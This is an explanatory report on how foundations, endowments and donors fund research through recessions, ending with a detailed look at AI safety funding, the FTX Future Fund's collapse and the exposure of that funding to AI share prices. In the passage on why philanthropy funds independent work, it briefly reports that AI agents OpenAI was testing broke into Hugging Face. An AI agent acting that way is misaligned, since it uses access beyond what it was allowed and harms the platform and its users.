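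Base grants and large bets also depend on each other. When CIFAR chose its neural network group in 2004, it could pick from researchers whose work universities and other funders had kept going. Without such modest support, a funder ready to make a large bet may find nobody left to fund.

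## What happens to endowments and foundation grants in a recession

Governments pay for research mainly from taxes. Large private foundations, and to a lesser degree universities, pay for it from investments, which usually lose value in a recession. How much of the loss reaches researchers, and how soon, depends on a few spending rules and on whether trustees follow them.

### The 5% rule

US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. The rate applies to the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding property used for its charitable work, minus any debt taken on to buy them, according to the IRS's *Minimum investment return*. The foundation may also subtract its taxes, according to the IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income*, so the true minimum is slightly below 5%.

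The asset value is a 12-month average for the year, and a foundation that falls short has until the end of the next year to make up the difference (Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* gives the example of a family foundation with a $50,000 gap). If it still hasn't made up the difference after a first penalty, the government can tax the missing amount at 100% (LegalFix's *§ 4942. Taxes on failure to distribute income*, which reproduces the tax code section).

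Grants, charitable loans and investments, and buildings or equipment for charitable use all count toward the 5%. Grants to organizations the foundation controls generally do not (IRS's *Qualifying distributions*). Reasonable administrative costs also count, and the law sets no limit on them, according to the IRS's *Administrative expenses treated as qualifying distributions*. A foundation that spends more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for several years to reduce what it has to pay later.

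A foundation can count money it sets aside for a specific project toward its required annual payout immediately, even though it has up to 60 months to pay the money out. The foundation has to convince the IRS that the project will go better this way, and the IRS's *IRC Section 4942(g)(2), Certain Set-Asides* gives long-term grants that keep a project going as an example. In principle, a foundation could set aside five years of a research group's costs during a boom and use that money to fund the group through the slump that followed.

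The minimum payout rule for foundations doesn't by itself protect researchers in a recession. The minimum is a share of current assets, so it falls with the market, just when researchers are losing other support. Universities don't have to spend any minimum share of their endowments.

### How averaging delays a cut

Suppose an endowment is worth 100 for two years, then falls to 70 in a crash. A funder that spends 5% of the current value cuts its grants from 5.0 to 3.5 at once. Many funders instead spend 5% of the average value over the last three years. In the year of the crash, that average is (100 + 100 + 70) / 3 = 90, so they spend 4.5.

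| | Endowment | 5% of current value | 5% of three-year average | Share of endowment needed to keep spending 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| Crash | 70 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.1% |
| First year of recovery | 80 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.3% |
| Second year of recovery | 90 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.6% |

Averaging makes the cut much smaller but delays it. Grants reach their lowest point, 4.0, in the second year of recovery. By then the endowment has regained two-thirds of its loss, and a funder using current values would be paying 4.5. A researcher who gets through the crash with only a small cut may lose more two years later, when the slump is reportedly over.

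To avoid any cut, the funder has to spend 7.1% of its shrunken endowment, then 6.3%, then 5.6% (last column). These figures are slightly too low because the extra spending shrinks the endowment further.

James Canales, who ran the James Irvine Foundation in California during the financial crisis, described averaging as a trade-off in which grants grow more slowly than the endowment in good years and fall less in bad ones. *Foundations and the Great Recession*, from the research organization Candid, reports that between a quarter and a third of US foundations said they used averaging in surveys from 2003 and 2009. It puts the share at 56% for community foundations, which raise money for a particular place, and 17% for independent ones. Most university endowments also use averaging, and Alberta's research endowment adopted a three-year average after losing value in the slump that began in 2000.

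### Assets and grants in three recessions

US foundations' total assets fell about 10%, from $486.1 billion in 2000 to $435.2 billion in 2002, according to the Foundation Center's annual report, *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (Lawrence and Mukai 2010). Giving barely changed, going from $30.5 billion in 2001 to $30.4 billion in 2002 and $30.3 billion in 2003, a drop of roughly 4% after inflation. As in the worked example, giving reached its low point late, in a year when assets were already rising.

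The 2008 crash hit foundations harder. Their investments lost 26% on average that year, according to Boney in *Foundation recovery likely slow*, though new gifts limited the fall in total assets to 17.2%, or $117.3 billion. In early 2010 Lawrence and Mukai estimated that giving had dropped 8.4% in 2009, which would have been by far the largest fall on record. That first estimate was much too pessimistic. The Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) put giving in 2010 at $45.7 billion, almost the same as in 2009 and only 2.1% below the 2008 peak.

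This steadiness comes partly from averaging and partly from deliberate choices. Nearly two in five of the foundations that answered a Foundation Center survey in late 2009 had drawn on their endowments to support their grants, and more than two-thirds had cut their own costs, such as by freezing salaries or traveling less. The Gates Foundation lost about 20% of its assets in 2008 and still raised its spending from $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, about 7% of its remaining assets. But only two of the 100 largest foundations had announced increases for 2009, according to Philanthropy News Digest's *Researchers Examine Foundation Expectations for Giving in 2009*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Financial Assets at Big Foundations Were Affected* (2009) reported that the Ford Foundation, whose assets had also fallen 20%, planned to cut its grants.

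The national total also doesn't show the large cuts at some of the biggest foundations. After inflation, grants from 31 of them fell 11%, from $7.9 billion in 2008 to $7.0 billion in 2010, and in 2014 they were still slightly below their peak (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Forecast for Major Funds* (2015)). Of 73 foundations that gave the newspaper estimates for 2010, 25 expected to give less than in 2009 and only 21 to give more, even though markets had risen sharply. This was because many of them based their plans on earlier years' earnings (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Despite Asset Gains, Most Grant Makers Will Keep Purse Strings Tight*).

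Researchers in an unpopular subject can lose grants even when total giving holds steady. Most foundations told the Foundation Center that the recession hadn't changed their priorities, but some said they were dropping grants outside them. A neural network group that a program officer had funded as an exception would be an obvious candidate for such a cut. New backers were also scarce, since the number of US foundations grew by only 0.5% in 2008, the slowest rate since 1981.

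*We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough* (Smith Arrillaga, 2026) uses figures from the annual Giving USA survey to show that foundations gave 15.6% more in 2020 than in 2019, after inflation. This is the best example of counter-cyclical giving by foundations as a group. But the 2020 recession lasted two months and share prices had recovered by August, so foundations could be generous without their endowments shrinking for long, whereas in 2009 nobody knew when the losses would end.

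### Universities that broke their own rules

Averaging protects grantees only if the funder sticks to the formula. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, a 2010 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) tested whether universities do. It used endowment data from 1986 to 2009 for about 200 American universities that award doctorates. The period included the slump of 2001–2002 and the 2008–09 academic year, when the average endowment lost 19.7%.

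Economists have proposed two theories of what an endowment is for. James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees should act as if their institution were immortal and treat all generations equally, which implies steady spending that changes little after one bad year. Fischer Black and Robert Merton saw an endowment as insurance that a university should draw on more when its other income falls, as a household spends its savings when someone loses a job.

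Universities followed neither theory. In a year when an endowment lost 10%, the university took out about 8% less than it otherwise would have. The drop was nearly 11% in a stricter comparison between universities of the same type, in the same state and year. Under an averaging rule, a loss during the year should not affect that year's payout. Gains of 10% had little or no immediate effect on payouts. Universities also did not reliably draw more from their endowments when government money fell.

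Brown and colleagues knew the exact payout formula for 69 universities and compared it with what each university paid out. After a loss equal to 10% of a university's annual budget, its payout rate was about half a percentage point below the rate its formula required, so a university whose rule called for 5% would have paid around 4.5%. The payout rate could still be higher than the year before, because the endowment had shrunk.

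Brown and colleagues favor the explanation that university leaders make these cuts because they value a large endowment for its own sake. They compared each endowment with its value when the current president took office. The extra cuts came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of that starting value, where a bad year could leave the president with a smaller endowment than he or she had inherited. Legal limits do not explain the cuts. Many states used to restrict spending from gifts whose market value had fallen below the original donation, but accounting for this hardly changed the results.

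This evidence is suggestive, though it rests on only about 12% of the observations. Prudence seems unlikely to explain the early cuts, because fear of further losses should affect presidents at all universities, not only those whose endowments are close to their value on the president's first day.

A loss equal to 10% of a university's budget led to 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors in the same year, compared with similar universities, and a further 6.1% reduction the next year. Secretaries and maintenance workers lost jobs at a similar rate, while the number of administrators didn't change.

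CIFAR's members and the holders of Canada's Discovery Grants relied on university salaries, so cuts like these can also hurt research that other funders support. If a fall in endowments stops hiring for two years, it hurts recent graduates most, especially those whose subject few departments wanted even before the fall.

Universities seem to take a longer view when investing than when making decisions about staff. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* describes research which found that university endowments buy risky assets after a crisis and sell them before a downturn.

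### Borrowing to give more in 2020

In June 2020 the Ford Foundation borrowed $1 billion by selling bonds, $300 million due in 2050 at 2.415% interest and $700 million due in 2070 at 2.815%. It said its trustees wanted to increase grants without taking money out of the endowment while markets were volatile. The loan let Ford raise its grants from $600 million a year to more than $1.1 billion in 2020 and 2021, according to its *FAQs*, and make them for three to five years instead of the usual one.

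Ford owes about $27 million a year in interest until 2050 and about $20 million a year after that. By 2070 it will have paid some $1.2 billion in interest on top of the $1 billion it borrowed. In return, Ford kept $1 billion invested that it would otherwise have had to sell. If that money earns 5% a year, it brings in $50 million annually, and Ford comes out well ahead. The danger is a long slump, because Ford would owe the same interest while its endowment shrank.

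Four other large foundations joined Ford, and the five promised about $1.7 billion in extra grants. The NonProfit Times' *$1.7 Billion in Cash, Debt Committed to Stabilize Nonprofits* lists the others' planned shares as $300 million from Kellogg, $200 million from Mellon and up to $100 million each from MacArthur and Doris Duke. Some later borrowed more than they had planned, and other foundations did the same as these five. The Rockefeller Foundation borrowed $700 million, about a tenth of it for renovating and building offices. By 2022 eight foundations had issued debt worth about $2.9 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Years On, Foundations Stand By Issuing Bonds in Pandemic* (2022).

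Two years later, all of the foundations stood by their decision to borrow, but said they were unlikely to do it again soon. Rockefeller's chief financial officer said he now had to answer to the credit rating agencies every year. The method also needed unusually low interest rates and a borrower like Ford, with a $16 billion endowment and the highest possible credit rating. A small foundation supporting a few researchers could not have borrowed on those terms.

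The Ford Foundation cut its grants in the 2009 crash but almost doubled them in 2020. Its endowment was larger by then and borrowing was cheaper, but most of the difference came from the trustees' decisions.

### Higher payouts after the federal cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration froze or canceled a large amount of federal money for American nonprofits. Smith Arrillaga and a colleague at the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, cite an estimate that federal grants fell by nearly 40%, or about $14 billion, in the administration's first eight months. Several foundations responded by spending more.

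The MacArthur Foundation budgeted $457 million for 2025, or 5% of its assets, but spent about $647 million, or 7.1%, according to *Transparency for Accountability* (Palfrey, 2026), a statement from the foundation's president. It budgeted $622 million for 2026 and has promised a 6% payout for 2027 and 2028, which should add another $190 million over the two years. After that it plans to return to 5.25%.

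The Marguerite Casey Foundation in Seattle gave away $130 million in 2025, about 15% of an endowment of roughly $870 million. Good investment returns kept the endowment at about $825 million in April 2026. The foundation now plans to give at least $50 million a year for ten years, 50% more than its recent average (Pollard, *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*, 2026). The California Endowment doubled its payout to 10%, adding about $160 million a year, according to an opinion article in the Santa Monica Daily Press, *California Foundations Must Give More to Combat Federal Cuts* (2026). The Hewlett Foundation added $50 million in 2025, and the Skoll Foundation planned to raise its grants by 30%.

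The Freedom Together Foundation, which has about $4 billion, also doubled its payout to 10%, but not in response to the cuts. It had been working on the change before the new administration took office, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Opens the Vault*.

These foundations were exceptions. Total foundation giving rose by only 3% after inflation in 2025, a fifth of the 2020 increase. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's May 2026 survey, a third of independent foundations reported a higher payout than in previous years, and 65% called theirs typical (*Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis*, 2026). More than half of the chief executives named some form of risk aversion as an obstacle. Foundations could not have replaced the estimated $14 billion of federal money in any case. MacArthur's extra $190 million in 2025 was a little over 1% of that amount.

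The richest foundations tend to stay close to the legal minimum. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report from a think tank that campaigns for higher payouts, puts the median payout in 2024 at 5.1% among the 144 private foundations with more than $1 billion. The Lilly Endowment, now the country's largest foundation, paid out only 3% that year and reached 5% in 2025 for the first time since 2009. Collins and colleagues blame weak enforcement and clever accounting for such low payouts. Lilly's was probably also low because its assets more than doubled after 2022 with the success of new weight-loss drugs. The minimum is based on a yearly average of assets, and foundations get an extra year to pay it, so payouts lag when assets grow that fast.

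The increases of 2025 and 2026 are counter-cyclical with respect to federal funding. But they came while share prices were rising, so they don't show what the same foundations would do in a stock market crash. *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (Palfrey, 2026), by MacArthur's president, lists a sharp fall in markets among the reasons the foundation might step back. Marguerite Casey has promised to give more than its $50 million in years when its investments return at least 10%, so its grantees will get the extra money in booms, when they are least likely to need it.

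### Preserving capital or spending it

Trustees have a good argument for protecting the endowment in a slump, because money spent at the bottom of the market can't share in the recovery. In the worked example, a funder that kept spending 5.0 would have an endowment of about 86.7 in the second year of recovery, compared with 90 for one that spent 5% of current value. It would have spent 3.0 more over the three years, but would lose about 0.17 a year afterwards for as long as the endowment lasts. Trustees also have duties to future applicants. MacArthur's founding documents require it to last forever, so that later generations can deal with problems nobody has thought of yet.

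Still, the funder keeps its researchers employed through the crash and ends up with an endowment less than 4% smaller. The benefit is largest when other funders are also cutting, because a group that loses all its support breaks up and is hard to reassemble. For example, established researchers who have no current Discovery Grant are much less likely to win one than those who are renewing.

The calculation changes if the market doesn't recover. Suppose the endowment starts at 70 and earns 5% a year after inflation. Spending 5.0 every year would reduce it to 48 after ten years and use it up after about 22. Trustees in the middle of a crash cannot tell whether the market will recover, and in early 2009 a long slump looked quite likely.

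A time limit removes most of this risk. If a funder holds its spending at 5.0 for three years, sees no recovery and then goes back to spending 5% of its endowment, it has about 64.5 left, compared with 69.5 if it had cut immediately. Its grants after that are 3.2 a year instead of 3.5. In return, researchers get three years to finish their work or find other funding. MacArthur's increase has an end date for a similar reason.

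The case for a permanently higher payout is weaker. Collins and colleagues estimate that the largest foundations would have given $23.4 billion more in 2024 if they had all paid out at least 10%, and note that foundations' investments returned 7.2% a year over the past five years, well above what most of them spent. But US consumer prices rose by more than 4% a year over those years. After inflation, a typical foundation earned less than 3%, so one that spent 5% was shrinking in real terms unless it received new gifts. At a 10% payout, an endowment earning 5% after inflation loses half its value in about 12 years. That is reasonable for a foundation that wants to spend down its endowment, as the System Development Foundation did, but not for one that researchers are counting on in the next slump.

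A temporary increase in payouts depends on trustees agreeing to it at the worst point of a crash, when their investments have just lost a quarter of their value. The universities that Brown and colleagues studied had written payout rules but cut payouts below what the rules called for. Trustees who want to raise payouts in a crash would do better to write the increase into their spending policy during a boom, with its trigger, amount and end date, and to give somebody outside the finance committee the right to invoke it.

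## Who pays for AI safety, and the FTX collapse of 2022

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and stop them from causing serious harm. Unlike neural network research in the late 1990s, it is in fashion with its funders, who expect to give it about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Most of the money comes from a few technology fortunes, though, and the field lost one of them in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it.

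### Who gives, and how much

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest current figures. Manifund, which runs a website where donors can fund small projects, last updated its list of funders on November 1. Many of the numbers are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
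| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not stated | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

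The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder pays another. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total.

How much Coefficient gave in 2025 depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund's $409 million is the sum of two of Coefficient's public funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety alone. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025 by the same definition as the $351 million.

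These are commitments, and a grant counts in full in the year Coefficient makes it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Researchers will therefore spend much less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026, and some of it will pay salaries in 2029.

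The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is one of the least certain figures. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. The program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so it may spend only a modest share on the safety of AI models. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it counts belongs to them.

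The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports other causes too. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a tally based on the recipients' websites, assigns 86% of that year's $34 million to AI. Jaan Tallinn financed the fund alone until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million in this year's main round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also supply most of Coefficient's money, and he is one of the main backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which outside evaluators recommend the grants. The table therefore lists more funds than there are independent sources of money.

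An organization can have several funders and still depend on a small group of donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of a safety institute in 2025. They include Coefficient and SFF, which now share a donor, and the AI Safety Fund, which was set up by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Manifund reports that the fund has announced no grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

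Grants of two or three years are long by this field's standards. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, and its grants for new projects last six to twelve months. A joint program from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others provides funding for one or two years. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years, but that is the life of the whole fund, not of any one grant. By contrast, Alberta funded Richard Sutton's chair for 15 years.

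Small grants can also become scarce while total funding grows. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. Its public database lists only 20 for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026. Its managers blamed this partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work.

### Governments and companies

Manifund's table leaves out government institutes and the companies' own safety teams, so it doesn't give a total for the field. The UK AI Security Institute runs one public program with a published size, the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. That is about 2% of what the listed funders expect to give this year, and not all of it is public money, since the backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences.

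In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for one year of work on understanding and controlling AI systems. DARPA's 1988 neural network program ran longer, for 28 months. Government institutes have trouble with staff as well as money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the American and British institutes have had a hard time keeping people.

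Companies can pay much more. Berger writes in his letter that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. Assuming a safety researcher costs $2 million a year, 200 would cost $400 million, about as much as Coefficient's two funds gave in 2025. Companies' spending on safety teams may therefore rival philanthropy, but this is only a rough guess. Companies also support outside researchers. In October, Nvidia promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

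Philanthropy pays for some work that companies can't credibly do themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two organizations, Redwood and METR, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. Its chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. An investigator funded by OpenAI would have found it harder to publish bad news.

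### The Future Fund's nine months

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange once worth $32 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* promised at least $100 million that year and said the fund could in principle spend up to $1 billion.

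By the middle of 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth about $20 million. Nearly half of the grants were for less than $50,000, so many of the recipients were probably individuals or very small groups. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. They had at least as much freedom as ONR's program officers once did, but Congress funded ONR, while the Future Fund depended on one young company.

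*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a much larger figure, from a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, leaving about $30 million for the other organizations.

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

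Some grantees lost money they had counted on but not yet received, and might already have hired an assistant or left a job. When Open Philanthropy asked affected grantees to apply for help, one asked whether money "committed but not received" meant the amount the fund had promised or the salaries and bills the grantee now had to cover. The exchange appears under Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*.

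Others had received their money and worried they would have to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, US law lets its managers reclaim some recent payments so that all its creditors share the losses. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a rule covering payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case since mid-August. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, without mentioning the Future Fund. By April none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand, but many also faced an ethical problem, since FTX's customers had lost their savings.

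Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, paid the most of any grantee whose settlement is described here. *EV updates* reports that the charities gave the FTX estate $26,786,503. This was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, so the 90-day rule did not limit the amount. Other grantees faced the threat of a lawsuit for two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for suing them passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Anyone the estate hadn't sued by then was probably safe, unless they had agreed to extend the deadline.

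### Who stepped in

Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to replace FTX, but its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* reported that its available capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected many more applications from FTX's grantees. It paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and effective altruism for what it hoped would be about a month, and said it would raise its standards. It kept its existing promises and offered money where a gap would seriously disrupt its main grantees.

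Commenters on the announcement disagreed about whether raising standards was right. One argued that there were as many good people and ideas as before but less money, so each extra dollar should achieve more than usual and Open Philanthropy ought to spend more. Another replied that projects don't deserve support just because FTX had funded them, and suggested three-month grants to help the weaker ones close down. Both arguments are sound, but a funder needs time to tell strong projects from weak ones, and FTX's grantees didn't have that time.

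Open Philanthropy helped some of the people and organizations that lost FTX funding. It gave a total of $753,162 to individuals who had to change their career plans, and listed its support for organizations separately. One replacement grant gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize to examples they have not seen before. Open Philanthropy's total support was larger than these two sums, but it never offered to replace FTX's grants as a whole, and it judged the applicants alongside everyone else.

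The lasting financial damage to AI safety looks small. Funding was tight in 2023, but by 2025 Coefficient alone was committing more to AI safety each year than the Future Fund had committed to all its causes in its first few months. The money came back too late for anyone who had already left the field, and spending totals don't show how many people did. Reputations also suffered. Berger told Smith in 2026 that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", although he didn't mention FTX.

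### Donors who own AI shares

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. It sold shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and its staff and founders have promised much of their wealth to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out three separate pools of money:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic has not said when it will start to spend them.
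- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on how long the employee has worked there. The matching shares are worth another $53 billion or so.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

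The first two pools were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, around the price in early trading on the first day. Two trading days later, they were worth $144 billion at $87.64 a share. The fund is also designed to grow in a boom. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set level, but Canelakes describes no matching provision for bad years.

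Most of the donors also cannot protect themselves by selling yet. Many employees have to hold most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to hold some of theirs until November 2027. Some of the money will go into donor-advised funds, which let a donor claim the tax benefit now and choose the charities later, with no minimum payout.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) mentions global health and animal welfare among the causes competing for it. But the pool is so large that even a small share would transform the field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion annually, and 1% of that annual sum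 would exceed everything Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

If AI shares lost half their value, a 10% payout would yield $18.5 billion. If cautious donors also cut their payout rate to 5%, it would yield about $9 billion, a quarter of the original estimate. Asked how much Anthropic's donors would give through Coefficient, Berger told Smith that "we have basically no idea".

TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is truer of expected funding than of current spending. Most of Coefficient's grant money still comes from the Facebook fortune. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Coefficient and its main donor now also give away the shares they receive when they invest in AI companies, normally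 to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial stake in the results of their policy work.

But Coefficient is already spending in expectation of the new money. It wants organizations to grow now so that they can use larger donations later, and it has encouraged grantees to submit bigger plans. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If the donations don't arrive, Redwood and Epoch will have much larger payrolls to cover when their current grants run out in 2028 and 2029. GiveWell (2025), which recommends global health charities, attributes Coefficient's renewed support for its work partly to an increase in the assets of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The increase in AI safety funding probably comes partly from the same gains.

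### What a crash would do

Large falls in technology shares are common. Nvidia's price dropped 60% in 2022, and Todd (*AI stocks could crash*, 2024) calculated from option prices that the stock had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half in any given year. Todd expected a crash to hurt AI safety politically as well as financially. People who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new rules would be harder to pass. Canceled projects and hostile press coverage would damage morale.

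He thought the loss of funding would probably be smaller than in 2023. That may no longer hold, because people in AI safety now expect far more money from donors whose wealth is in AI companies. One of his reasons to expect a crash was that AI revenue might grow too slowly, but Coefficient now calls the leading companies' revenue growth "unprecedented". Share prices can still fall if investors expected even faster growth or if interest rates rise.

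Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, they have more money to reduce the growing danger, and if it stalls, they are poorer but the problem is less urgent. The hedge works well if shares fall because the technology has stalled, but fails if they fall because of a price war or a recession while the models keep improving. Todd doubted the hedge would be complete. He thought a 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, but would barely change his view of how much to spend on safety.

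Todd also thought that selling the shares would be very expensive. He expected AI companies to beat the wider market by a factor of ten or more if AI transformed the economy, so a donor who held only an ordinary index fund would give up at least 90% of the potential gains. One commenter objected that donors who need AI companies to prosper have a reason to oppose strict limits on them. Todd shared this concern but thought selling would cost too much.

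Government money would probably fall more slowly than donations, because it comes from taxes. But a minister who had justified a safety institute by the speed of AI progress would find the institute harder to defend in a slump, especially during a budget squeeze. The Alignment Project would have a further problem, because several of its backers are AI companies.

AI companies' own safety teams are at risk too. A commenter on a 2025 forum post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, pointed out that AI companies can cut research and training quickly, whereas data centers need years of use to pay for themselves. Safety research is among the spending that is easy to cut. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, while AI investment was booming. A fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the company's ability to pay safety staff, the value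 of the shares those staff have pledged to charity, and the value of the company's matching donations.

### The case that a bust would help

The same forum post argues, more hopefully, that a crash would be the best moment to restrict AI companies, because they would have less money to fight regulation and the public would be angry about the waste. It warns that AI safety groups are badly placed to use this opportunity, because they have few links with the artists, privacy campaigners and other groups who already oppose the industry. Several commenters doubted that the industry would be so weak. They expected Microsoft, Amazon or Google to support or buy struggling laboratories, and people to keep using AI.

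Both sides could be partly right, because restricting companies and paying for research are different policies. Voters who felt cheated by the AI industry might welcome stricter rules but see no reason to spend public money studying the dangers of a technology that had just disappointed them.

The case that a bust would make research cheaper is stronger. Coefficient says that grantees often need more money for computing and for salaries that compete with those of AI companies, and a bust would probably lower both costs. If all its costs fell by 40%, a laboratory that spends $35 million a year could do the same work on an income of $21 million. One commenter expected computing to stay cheap for at least three years, the working life of the chips already installed. The low prices would also help researchers who want to build more powerful AI.

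Some of the DeepMind staff in Edmonton who lost their jobs in 2023 had other jobs to go to because public funding for AI was still growing, whereas Alberta's graduates of the late 2000s had found few openings.

A few funders have tried to stay independent of the AI industry. The Astralis Foundation pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries", none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Together with Beckers's fund, it expects to provide about $110 million this year, or 6% of the total in Manifund's table. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, though that sum covers all its causes, and some of those donors may own AI shares.

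Independence from AI companies protects a funder's judgment more than it protects its budget because, as Todd notes, if those companies lost value, other investments would probably fall too. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy stressed that Meta shares were a smaller part of its main donors' wealth than many people assumed. Yet it reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that its available assets "fell by half and then recovered half their losses", leaving about three-quarters of the original amount.

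## Endowments, multi-year grants and reserves for AI safety

An endowment, a multi-year grant or a reserve can delay the effect on an AI safety institute's researchers when a crash halves its donors' wealth. The three differ greatly in cost.

Suppose the institute costs $10 million a year. That would pay for roughly 30 people, based on the budget in Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, budgeted $4.1 million for 2026 to employ the equivalent of 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16. That is about $320,000 a person, including program costs and overheads.

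| | Endowment | Five-year grant | Two-year reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money needed | $222 million at a 4.5% payout rate | $50 million | $20 million |
| Protects against | Loss of other funders, indefinitely | Loss of other funders until the grant ends | A sudden fall in income |
| Who controls it | Trustees | The funder | The institute's managers and board |
| Main weakness | Trustees hoard the money or drift from its purpose | The funder breaks its promise or doesn't renew | Managers spend it early or use it to put off cuts |

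For the price of one endowment, a funder could give five-year grants to four such institutes, or two-year reserves to eleven.

### How each one copes with a slump

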